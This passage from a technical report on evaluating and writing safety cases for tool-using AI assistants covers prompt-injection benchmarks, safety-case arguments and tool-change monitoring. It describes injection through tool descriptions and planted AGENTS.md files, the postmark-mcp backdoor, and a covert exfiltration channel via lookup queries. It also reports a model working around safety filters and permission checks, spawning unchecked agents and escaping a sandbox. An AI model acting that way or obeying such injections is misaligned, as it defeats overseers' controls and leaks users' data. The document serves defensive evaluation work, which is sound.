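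The samples are also too small for fine distinctions. MCP-SafetyBench has 245 cases, so a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and most models next to each other in its ranking are effectively tied. It runs each case three times, which reduces the randomness in each case's result but doesn't add new cases. Risky-Bench has 50 tasks for each combination of domain and attack route. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 8 of the 50 tasks with hostile text in the shopping environment, and that 16% failure rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 29%.

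Most of these numbers are also out of date. The newest models tested in MSB, MCP-SafetyBench and OpenAgentSafety are from 2025. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 have done much better in some tests, but the improvement is uneven. Sakib and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable to attacks through tool descriptions.

Both MSB and MCP-SafetyBench found that more capable models were easier to attack, apparently because they follow all instructions better, including the attacker's. In MCP-SafetyBench, the correlation between completing tasks and resisting attacks was −0.57. SABench suggests that this trade-off is not inevitable, at least for accidents. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each reached the user's goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

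SABench is also the closest to C's daily work. Each task comes with a set *A* of authorised changes. If *W* is the set of changes the agent actually made, the unauthorised ones are

*W* \ *A*

meaning everything in *W* that is not in *A*. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two emails with that subject. Nothing is authorised until the agent asks which one, and the models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of such tasks. When the relevant records were spread over several tools, the rate of unauthorised changes was 21.0%, compared with 9.4% when the target stood alone. Every run had the same three tools, so this is an effect of linked data rather than of a longer tool list. An employee who turns on a calendar connector and a ticket connector is likely to create such links.

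C's evaluator can therefore reuse other studies' methods more safely than their numerical results. MSB creates malicious tools by altering legitimate ones. It changes the name slightly, adds an advertisement or a hidden instruction to the description, or makes the tool request an extra input or return a false error message. The firm could make the same alterations to copies of its own ten connectors and run them in the twelve configurations. In the same runs, it could also detect accidents by listing the authorised changes for each task, as SABench does.

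### What a test report has to state

Another firm with a similar office application may want to use C's results, and C's own operator will want to repeat the tests after an update. A summary such as "the assistant resisted 99% of attacks" doesn't give either of them enough detail. Microsoft recommends that suppliers publish which models and applications they tested their servers with, and how. An operator's report needs more than that because it describes a whole configuration. The entries on the right are invented examples for configuration 4 of the twelve.

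| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's full version name, with the settings for randomness and reasoning |
| Harness | Version 8.2 of the office application, with the complete system prompt |
| Tools | Mail, files, browser and connectors 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, with version numbers and saved copies of all descriptions |
| Permissions | Can read and send mail as a test employee, read all client files and pay invoices up to 1,000 euros |
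| Safeguards active | Injection filter on; approval of outgoing mail switched off for the test |
| Environment | Simulated mail and files; real connectors in test accounts |
| Attack budget | 300 different texts, half in emails and half in tool descriptions, with one attempt each and no chance to adapt |
| Valid runs | 300 started; 264 reached the attack text |
| Attempts | The model tried to make a forbidden payment or send forbidden mail in 9 runs |
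| Effects | 2 of the 9 attempts succeeded; the payment limit stopped the other 7 |

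## Writing a safety case for a specific configuration

The test report for configuration 4 records what happened in 300 runs, but the accounting firm still has to decide whether its staff may use that configuration. To decide, it needs a safety case, which is a written argument that uses the test results, the inventory and the limits in the software to reach a conclusion about safety.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since written them for military aircraft, cars and high-rise buildings. In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed them for the most capable AI models. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority that year, and its researchers later wrote templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack skills.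 Developers have since published arguments about real models, and safety engineers have begun to criticise those arguments.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has a top claim, usually broken down into smaller claims. Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. Here is a small piece of the case for deployment B:

- **Claim:** No customer can see another customer's record through B.
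- **Argument:** The model gets records only from the record tool, and that tool opens only the record of the customer who is logged in. Whatever the model asks for, it never has anyone else's record to show.
- **Evidence:** The tool list, the record tool's code, and 200 direct requests for other customers' records, all of which the tool rejected.

People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this in the AI Security Institute's cyberattack template, which puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. For B, someone could put "300 clean conversations" under the claim about customer records. Those conversations would support the claim only if they resembled the ones future customers will have, and the safety case would contain no argument that they do. A written argument also makes later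 changes easier to judge. If B gets a second tool that reads records, for example, the first sentence of the argument above is no longer true.

In safety engineering, a *defeater* is a reason to doubt a step in an argument. A second source of records is a defeater for B's argument. The people responsible for a case should either remove each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", where a document merely approves a decision that someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers writing a proper case collect evidence of risk from the start of development. That is good practice, but a firm in a hurry may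 not follow it.

### Why the top claim has to name the configuration

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise its clear structure but report that they couldn't tell what system it covered. "AI model" might have meant the language model alone, or the model with its harness, memory, tools and safeguards. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers had to supply a definition.

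Because of this uncertainty, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment. They held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research.

For C, "the office assistant is safe" would have the same problem. A claim that someone could check might read:

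> The firm's staff use model version M for client accounts in office application 8.2, with mail, files, a browser and connectors 1, 3 and 4, under the recorded permissions and safeguards. In this configuration, at most 1% of attack campaigns of up to 100 emails result in client data reaching an outsider.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, separate three factors outside the model that are useful for checking whether such a claim is complete: the *deployment context* (the use and the environment), the *affordances*, and the *permissions* to use those affordances. The claim about C covers all three. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances. If the claim names connectors 1, 3 and 4, an administrator should therefore lock the other seven rather than ask staff to leave them off, because a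 request would make the claim depend on every employee complying.

### Cannot, prevented or will not

A safety case can argue that the model is unable to do harm, that the deployment prevents the harm, or that the model will not do it even though it could. These are usually called *inability*, *control* and *trustworthiness* arguments, and each fails under different changes to the model's tools.

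| Argument | Example | Changes of tools that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model cannot do it | The model is too unreliable to carry out a long fraud | A tool that supplies the missing skill, or a better harness |
| Control: the deployment prevents it | The refund tool rejects anything above 50 euros | Another route to the same effect, wider credentials, or a shell |
| Trustworthiness: the model will not do it | The model ignores instructions hidden in mail | Any tool that brings in new kinds of text or situations, even one that only reads |

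DeepMind's case is an inability argument. Its premises are that severe harm through scheming requires both the stealth of a highly skilled human and *situational awareness* (an understanding of one's own circumstances), and that Gemini lacks at least one of them. Barrett and colleagues challenge the first premise by citing two accidents. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither required stealth, because the software already had access to a critical system and the ordinary controls failed.

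DeepMind's case was about deliberate sabotage rather than accidents, but how much stealth sabotage requires depends on the model's tools. An action that does its damage in 45 minutes doesn't have to stay hidden for long, so a new tool could defeat the first premise without any change to the model.

Poor tools can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the biology tests of one of Anthropic's newest models, in which the participating teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these problems to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's capability. An inability argument based on such a test would weaken once someone fixed the tools.

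Control arguments can still hold when the model changes. B's refund limit works equally well for an honest model and a dishonest one, provided the model can't get around it. That condition is itself an inability claim, and it can be false. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which Mythos worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. Very rarely, it started further agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. In an external test, it also used a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. A shell gives a model many more ways to find such flaws, so adding one weakens every control argument in the case.

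A limit can also work perfectly but not address the relevant risk. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a sandbox controls access to the computer but doesn't establish that a particular tool call is authorised for the user's task. For example, C's mail tool could send a client's tax return to the wrong person even if its sandbox worked perfectly.

Trustworthiness arguments are the easiest to invalidate, because a model's behaviour depends on everything in its context. Sakib and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 resisted hidden instructions in tool outputs much better than those in tool descriptions. The description of a connector that can only look up exchange rates might therefore invalidate the argument that C's model ignores hidden instructions, even though the connector adds almost nothing to what C can do. A newer model may also be worse in some respects.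 Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. This would matter to B's operator because a customer can easily claim to be a manager.

Real safety cases often combine these arguments. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 uses an alignment assessment to argue that the model has no dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It then argues that the model was unable to undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The trustworthiness argument therefore depends on an inability argument. A harness that made the model more reliable could weaken the whole case, even if the model's goals stayed the same.

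### What the developer promises and what the operator shows

The accounting firm can't examine how the model was trained, and the model developer can't inspect the firm's connectors. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a study of language models in cars, describes this as a division between *upstream* assurance by the model's provider and *downstream* assurance of the finished vehicle. It finds that two standards, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction, do not yet fully cover language models.

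The car industry has a procedure for parts whose maker doesn't know which vehicle they will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The maker of a microcontroller, for example, writes down assumptions about the future car, such as the supply voltage and an external circuit that restarts the chip if it freezes. It then develops the chip to meet safety requirements under those assumptions. The carmaker must then check each assumption against the real vehicle. If one is false, it must change the design or show that the difference does no harm.

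*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is the general theory behind this division of work. A component has a contract (*A*, *Γ*), which means that if the assumption *A* holds, the component guarantees *Γ*. For C, the developer's guarantee might be that the model attempts to send client data to a stranger in at most 1% of attack campaigns by mail. It should concern attempts because the developer doesn't control the software that might stop them. The assumptions could look like this:

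| The developer assumes | The firm shows | A connector that breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees only tool descriptions that someone has reviewed | The application compares each description with a saved copy and blocks any that differ | One whose supplier rewrites the description every week |
| A filter checks all tool outputs for hidden instructions | The harness logs contain a filter result for every output | One that returns images the filter can't read |
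| The model has at most 40 tools | The saved tool list has 31 entries | One that adds 300 tools |

This contract is a made-up example. System cards provide some of the material for a real one, but the operator still has to work out which conditions the reported results depend on, and may lack the information to do so.

### Can a language model have a contract?

A chip's contract depends on the chip meeting its specification every time, apart from rare faults, and being unaffected by the labels on the parts around it. But a language model may follow a hidden instruction once in a hundred attempts, and it reads the description of every tool, which can affect its behavior.

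Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, address the statistical part of this objection by attaching a probability to each guarantee. Their position paper is about safeguards that run one after another inside a single system, where each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. For example, a care robot is told to visit three residents' rooms. The first layer checks its plan against the instruction and the rules, such as rest hours. The second checks whether the robot may act in its current surroundings, and blocks it from entering a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third controls its movements so that it doesn't hit anyone.

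If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the three failure rates. Therefore

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

If the three layers work 99%, 98% and 97% of the time, the system is safe at least 94% of the time, whether or not the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues also give a supposedly tighter lower bound that adds back the chance of each pair of layers failing together, but it is wrong. Suppose one fault makes all three layers fail together 10% of the time, and nothing else fails. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 100%.

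The same reasoning can connect two companies, although Bensalem and colleagues did not design it for that. If the developer's guarantee holds with probability *p* whenever the assumptions are true, and the operator shows that they are true with probability *q*, then

P(guarantee holds) ≥ *p* × *q*

With *p* = 99% and *q* = 95%, the result is about 94%. Most of the remaining 6% comes from cases where the assumptions fail and the developer promises nothing. The firm could therefore gain more by checking its own connectors than by waiting for a slightly better model.

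Safeguards that back each other up give less protection when their failures are correlated. Suppose C has two mail filters, and a bad message gets out only if both miss it. If each filter misses 1% of bad messages, 0.01% get out when the failures are independent, but 1% get out when both filters use the same language model and miss the same messages. The robot is different because every layer has to work, so it is better for failures to coincide than to be spread over different occasions.

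The interaction between the model and its tools is harder to deal with. The formula with *p* and *q* doesn't require independence, but *p* has to be correct for the tools the model will have, and the developer measured it with other tools. The two-part case therefore saves work only if the assumptions are strict enough that any toolset meeting them leaves *p* about the same. A limit of 40 tools is easy to verify, but it may not keep *p* from changing. Attackers also choose deliberately among the inputs that the assumptions allow, so an average over test inputs could be much too optimistic.

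Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. This requires a way to measure the size of a violation, which they acknowledge doesn't yet exist for the meaning of text. Nobody can therefore calculate how far a new tool description is in meaning from the ones the developer tested.

So the contract works well for facts about the deployment that software can check, such as which descriptions the model sees. For the model's behaviour, C's evaluator should treat the developer's percentage as a first estimate and test it with the firm's own connectors.

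### Any connector that meets the limits

A safety case that names three connectors no longer applies when the firm wants to add a fourth. The firm might prefer a claim about any connector that meets stated limits, including connectors not yet built. The closure from the inventory makes such a claim possible for control arguments.

Let *K* be what C can do without connectors, and let *P* be the list of capabilities that a connector may have. If every connector stays within *P*, then any number of them together adds at most *P*. Because adding capabilities never makes the closure smaller,

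cl(*K* ∪ any permitted connectors) ⊆ cl(*K* ∪ *P*)

If the larger closure contains nothing forbidden, every permitted combination is safe under the rules. This also rules out connectors that are safe separately but unsafe together, because the calculation includes every capability in *P* at once.

With a reliable mail check and a restricted browser, C has no way to send data out. *P* may therefore include reading more private data and more text from strangers, but it may not include any way to send data out.

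This excludes more connectors than it seems to. Even a lookup tool sends its supplier the query, and a model under an attacker's influence could put client data in the query. Limiting queries to a fixed menu, such as 150 currency codes, would not prevent this. Each choice of code carries about seven bits of information, so a hostile supplier working with the attacker could receive a ten-digit account number in five calls. To close the channel, the firm would have to run the connector on its own machines without internet access, using a downloaded table of rates.

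Software that the supplier doesn't control has to enforce each limit, such as a network rule that blocks all outgoing traffic.

Trustworthiness arguments are much harder to extend to a class of connectors, because limiting what a connector can do doesn't limit how its text can influence the model. The firm could remove most of that text by writing its own tool descriptions and accepting only numbers and dates as outputs. Testing a random sample of connectors would not be enough. If 59 sampled connectors showed no problem, the firm could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the population were bad, but an attacker could publish a new bad connector the next day and advertise it to the firm's staff.

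An approved list is therefore the only sound choice when a connector returns free text that the safety case relies on the model to resist, runs on the supplier's machines and receives private data, or offers a shell. C's connectors for customer messages and shared documents would each need approval.

A fixed list of tools also requires fewer controls in the surrounding software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* sets out seven requirements for controlling an agent's authority. For a deployment with one organisation, one agent and preconfigured tools, it treats only two as essential: establishing the agent's identity and enforcing rules while it runs. It also considers an audit trail important, mainly for compliance. All seven requirements become critical when agents from several organisations discover tools as they run and pass work to each other, including limits on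 the combined effect of many permitted actions.

### Fragments of a case for A, B and C

The following fragments each deal with one kind of harm. C has all its connectors off.

| | A: chat assistant | B: support agent | C: office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A cannot send or change anything outside the conversation | Undeserved refunds stay at an acceptable level, never above 500 euros a day | Client data reaches an outsider in at most 1% of attack campaigns by mail |
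| Argument | The harness has no tools to run, so it displays everything the model writes as text | The payment software allows one refund per order, 50 euros per refund and 500 euros per day | The model rarely follows hidden instructions. If it does, an employee must approve the mail, and the browser opens only sites the firm controls |
| Evidence | An empty tool list, and imitation tool calls that had no effect | Direct requests that break each limit, including several sent at the same moment | 300 clean campaigns, tests of the browser's restrictions, and a trial in which employees reviewed planted bad messages |
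| Weakest premise | The chat window displays text and does nothing else | Someone notices abuse within a few days | Employees recognise a bad message |

Even without tools, A may be able to send data out, because many chat windows load images and an image's address can carry data. Hidden instructions in a document that a user pastes in could exploit this, so A's argument is less simple than it looks. A also needs a separate argument about harmful advice, which would have to rely on the model's behaviour.

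In B's case, the daily total reduces the possible loss the most. With only the limits of 50 euros per refund and one refund per order, a shop with 2,000 orders a month could lose 100,000 euros a month. The daily total caps the loss at 500 euros a day, but that still adds up to 182,500 euros over a year. The claim that the loss is acceptable therefore depends on someone reading the refund reports, and no test of the model can show that someone does.

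C has the weakest case. In Anthropic's approval study, 13.6% of developers refused a dangerous command. If C's employees do no better and the model attempts a leak in 1% of campaigns, approval reduces the rate of completed leaks only to about 0.86%. The firm should run the trial with planted messages before it relies on approval at all. It could also make the mail tool reject any address that isn't in the client's file. This would stop mail to strangers whatever the employees do, but not mail to the wrong client.

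The person who writes a safety case is usually not the best person to find its weakest premise. Barrett and colleagues started by assuming the system was unsafe and wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments against deployment. A colleague who spends an afternoon on a counter-case for C would probably start with the approval step.

### One model released in two forms

Safety arguments can differ between deployments of identical weights, as with Anthropic's current top model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access.

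The September 2026 card for version 5.1 lays out the case more clearly, using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, so it can no longer argue inability there. The case for Fable relies on control, including filters that check conversations as they happen. For Mythos users in the life sciences, who get looser filters, the case depends more on vetting. For the higher threshold, Anthropic still argues inability for both forms of the model, but states some uncertainty.

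Mowshowitz agrees that version 5.2 also remains below the higher threshold, but doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. If it misses one, the inability argument could fail for both Fable and Mythos, because they share the same weights.

A third product, Claude Security, uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for weaknesses and suggest repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without being vetted for direct access to Mythos. Presumably the product's narrow purpose provides some of the protection that vetting provides elsewhere.

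The card calls Fable and Mythos two "configurations" and states which one each section tested, which is good practice. But the two differ in safeguards, not tools. A customer can use Fable in a plain chat window or give it a mailbox and ten connectors, and it is still called Fable. The card also describes Mythos inconsistently, as having more permissive safeguards in one place and none in another. Anyone who uses a Mythos result in a safety case needs to know which description applies to that test.

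### What developers assume about tools

Anthropic publishes a system card for each model, as well as *risk reports* that cover all its models at a given date. A risk report covers security controls and deployment safeguards as well as the models' properties. Both kinds of document belong to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

These documents make assumptions about tools, but mostly in general terms. In one risk report, Anthropic considers a model with "access to powerful affordances within an organization" that might misuse them. The card for version 5.1 narrows this to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and conceal it. Assuming powerful tools is sensible when assessing catastrophic risk, because a safety case that holds for them should usually hold for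 weaker tools too, at least if it rests on control or on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe.

Individual tests rest on more specific assumptions. In the human-run biology exercises for version 5.1, participants generally had web search and research tools, so the inability argument applies to a model with tools of that kind. A laboratory that connects specialised design software may give the model help that the exercises did not include.

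None of this covers the accounting firm's main worry, the theft of a client file. That would be a disaster for the firm but not a catastrophe as Anthropic defines the term, so even with a perfect risk report, someone would still have to write the safety case for C.

### Model, system or company

People who write and review safety cases disagree about what a case should cover. DeepMind made a claim about a model. This has practical advantages, because only the developer can study the model's training and internals, and one good case could serve thousands of operators. But the reviewers' difficulty with the term "AI model" shows how hard it is to state such a claim without specifying the model's tools.

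The traditional definition of a safety case supports writing one for the whole system, since it concerns safety "for a given application in a given operating environment", as quoted by Feakins and colleagues. They also criticise proposals to write separate cases for stages such as pretraining, because the stages affect one another. The same criticism applies to a case divided between developer and operator, unless the operator's part combines the parts and examines how they interact. The main drawback of a whole-system case is the work it takes. Four person-months would be far too much for B, and few accounting firms could do that work for C.

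Others want to assess the developer as well. Barrett and colleagues argue that product tests alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm, and that reviewers also need evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test flights don't crash. They disagree with Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments from organisational culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a safe organisation matters even more when a system is more capable and less transparent.

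When the possible harm is severe, a safety case also needs evidence about how people designed, reviewed and monitored the system, because testing can't provide enough confidence. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than one run in a million, a tester would need about three million realistic runs without a disaster, and no one can get that many for C or for a frontier model. But evidence of good processes at the developer doesn't establish whether C's browser can reach the open web.

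The top claim makes most sense as a claim about the system, because the harm happens there. Evidence about the model and the companies then supports that claim, and how much a case needs depends on what could go wrong. B's refund fragment needs almost no evidence from the model developer, because the payment software enforces the limits. C's case depends on the model resisting hidden instructions, so the firm needs to know how the developer tested that resistance and with which tools.

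## Keeping the evaluation valid when tools change

The safety case for C covers one model version, one version of the office application and connectors 1, 3 and 4. Any of these can change while the product keeps its name and looks the same to the staff. After such a change, the test results may no longer apply to the system in use. The firm has to notice changes and decide which ones need new tests.

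### A mail tool that began copying every message

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a backdoor in postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending mail through the email service Postmark. A developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of software packages. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. The tool still sent the mail and reported success, so the model could not detect the change.

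Koi describes a tool that people had come to rely on every day, but the dates suggest that they had little time to do so. The developer uploaded the package on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives 17 September as the date of the malicious version. The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked every day is based on guesses about how many copies were in use and how much mail each organisation sent.

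A firm that tested version 1.0.15 would have got a correct result, but only for as long as it kept that version. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but anyone who had already installed version 1.0.16 still had to remove it and change every password that had been sent by email.

### A planted file of instructions

A deployment can also change without any supplier changing a tool. On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a planted file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Coding agents look for such files in the folder where they start and treat the contents as rules. This one contained an instruction to install a malicious npm package. Forever's software stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, and the company could not find out how the file had got there.

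*An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the installation step near the end. In Forever's own tests, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Forever sells protection against such attacks and designed the tests itself, so the figure is weak evidence about other settings. But the situation is common, since about half of Forever's customers start coding agents in their Downloads folders.

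The agent's tools were the same before and after the file appeared, so a check of the tool list would have found no change. If C's application picks up standing instructions from files in folders, the firm has to monitor those files too.

### Which changes need new tests

After a change, the firm can do nothing, run a short *regression test* (repeating some earlier tests to see whether anything has got worse), run a new evaluation, or suspend a connector or the whole deployment.

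| Change | How the firm can see it | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier edits a tool's description | The text differs from the saved copy | A regression test; suspension if the new text gives the model unrelated instructions |
| A supplier edits a tool's code | A new version or changed files, if the firm installs the code; often nothing, if the supplier runs it | A code review and a regression test; suspension if the code contacts a new address |
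| A server adds tools | The tool list has new entries | Nothing while the application withholds them; a new evaluation before the model gets them |
| The harness starts loading tools on demand | The harness's own log of what it showed the model | A new evaluation, unless the earlier tests used the same loading method and tools |
| A user adds a connector | A change in the application's settings | Suspension of that connector until a new evaluation covers it |
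| Credentials widen | A permission request, or the permissions listed on the credential | A new evaluation if the model can now do more; otherwise nothing |
| The developer upgrades the model | The version name, if the developer reports it | A new evaluation |

If the table doesn't cover a change, the firm can start by recomputing the closure. If a forbidden outcome has become possible, the firm should block the change, whatever the test results. If the closure is the same but the model reads different text, the firm should run at least a regression test, because the new text may change what the model tends to do. A change that affects neither the closure nor the text usually needs no test.

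A model upgrade is the main exception, because it may change how the model behaves even if the closure and the text are unchanged. Direct tests of hard limits, such as B's refund cap, usually remain valid after an upgrade. Whether a change is also a "substantial modification" under EU law is a separate question.

### What MCP announces

MCP has a message for announcing changed tools, but both the server and the client have to opt in. Under the July 2026 specification, a server that has declared support for the message *should* send it when its list of tools changes, and only to clients that have subscribed (Model Context Protocol, 2026, page on tools). The server may agree to send only some of the notices a client requests (Model Context Protocol, *Subscriptions*, 2026). If the connection to a server on the user's computer breaks, the client must subscribe again, because the server keeps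 no record of the subscription.

The notice contains no details of the change, so the client has to fetch the tool list again and compare it with the old one. The list can also change during a task. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python developers, calling one tool makes the server add another, which searches notes.

A client that doesn't subscribe to the notices can rely on the period for which each list counts as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* presents this period as a supplement to the notices. The supplier chooses how long the period lasts. If it lasts a day, C's application may combine yesterday's tool descriptions with today's code.

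Neither mechanism covers a change to the code alone, as in postmark-mcp. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, servers *should* identify themselves in every result, but a dishonest supplier can keep reporting the old version. The operator also has to watch for credentials that gain wider access. Since November 2025 the protocol has supported *incremental consent*, in which a connector asks for further permissions as it needs them. An employee who approved a read-only connector in May could give it write access in June with one more click.

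*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that MCP's July revision moved the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the people who build and run applications. This seems to overstate the difference for changed tools. The old sessions didn't vet a tool's description or code. Tool lists also no longer vary between connections, which makes them easier to compare. In both versions, the application decides whether a new tool goes straight to the model or waits for someone's approval.

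### Pinned versions, hashes and registries

*Pinning* fixes the exact version of a tool, so an update takes effect only when the operator chooses. A firm that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept its mail private. Pinning works only for software the firm installs itself, because a supplier that runs a connector on its own machines can replace the code at any time.

Evaluators who pin a tool to a specific version also need to check that the code they receive is that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. It affected four major coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces had pinned each plugin to a reviewed version, and the agents requested that version but never verified that the code they received matched it.

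Such a check can use a *hash*, a short code computed from a file or text that in practice changes with any edit. For C, the application could hash each tool's name, description, input schema and annotations, and compare the result with the one saved at approval. If the hashes differ, the application should block the tool. Showing the model the old description instead would be risky, because the supplier may have changed the code too.

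A hash detects changes only in the content it covers. By Koi's account, the added line was the only change in version 1.0.16, so a hash of the code would have caught it but a hash of the tool descriptions would not. Hashing the code is not always enough. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) recounts a June 2026 demonstration with a *skill*, a text file of instructions that users install for an agent. A security firm got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces, where it passed every check, and then replaced the content behind a link in the file. The file didn't have to change, so its hash could stay the same. For C, the safest policy is to reject any tool or skill that fetches instructions from an outside address.

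A *signed registry* is a catalogue whose entries carry digital signatures. A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16 like any other release.

Registries can also distribute tampered copies of legitimate software. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, the code editor Cursor's marketplace offered a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The affected releases were the Windows and macOS builds of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313. An Anthropic employee said the versions on Anthropic's own channels were fine. An inventory should therefore record each copy's source and hash as well as its name and version number.

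Microsoft recommends a registry that pins tool definitions and detects changes to them, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). A *gateway*, a program that all calls to MCP servers pass through, can compare the current definitions with the pinned ones. This would suit C, because the firm could check every connector in one place. The Model Context Protocol announcement explains that, since the July revision, calls to remote servers carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. But the gateway still can't check the code on a supplier's machine.

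New tools should stay blocked until the evaluator approves them. The gateway has to keep them off the list of tools the model sees and reject any calls to them. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server might hide a tool from some users without preventing them from calling it. To suspend a tool, the firm therefore has to remove it from the list, reject calls to it, and cancel the connector's credentials.

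### A log of the tools the model was given

The operator also needs a record of the configuration each conversation used. A list of enabled connectors is too coarse if the harness loads tools on demand, because two employees with identical settings may have different tools in the model's context. For every request to the model, C's harness should record the model version, the hash of each tool definition it included, the connector versions, the permissions and any instruction files. It can store the full text behind each hash once.

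Only the harness can produce this log, because a server can record which list it returned but not which parts of it the model received. Since MCP no longer has sessions, the application must link the log entries by giving each conversation its own identifier. The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature and suggests OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does, as one replacement. The log should mask the identifiers that servers now use to keep state between calls, because Kale warns that anyone who can read such an identifier may be able to misuse it.

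With such a log, the firm can calculate the share of conversations whose toolset matches a tested configuration. If 9,400 of last month's 10,000 conversations match, the safety case doesn't cover the other 600. After an incident like postmark-mcp, the firm could use the same log to find which conversations had used the bad version.

### What a short regression test can detect

The claim about C allows client data to reach an outsider in at most 1% of attack campaigns, and 300 clean campaigns support it. Suppose a regression test repeats 60 of them. If an update has raised the failure rate to *p*, the chance that the test shows at least one failure is

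1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁰

Sixty campaigns run after the update have a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the new failure rate is 5%, but only a 70% chance if it is 2%, twice the permitted rate. If all sixty are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, so they can't establish the 1% claim by themselves. The firm can keep relying on the original 300 campaigns only if it also has a reason to think the update made little difference, such as a code review showing that the only change was a corrected spelling.

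A regression test can also raise a false alarm. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, well within the claim, a test of 60 campaigns still has a 26% chance of at least one failure. After a single failure, the firm should hold back the update, look for the cause and run a full evaluation before it blames the supplier.

### Auditing every new affordance

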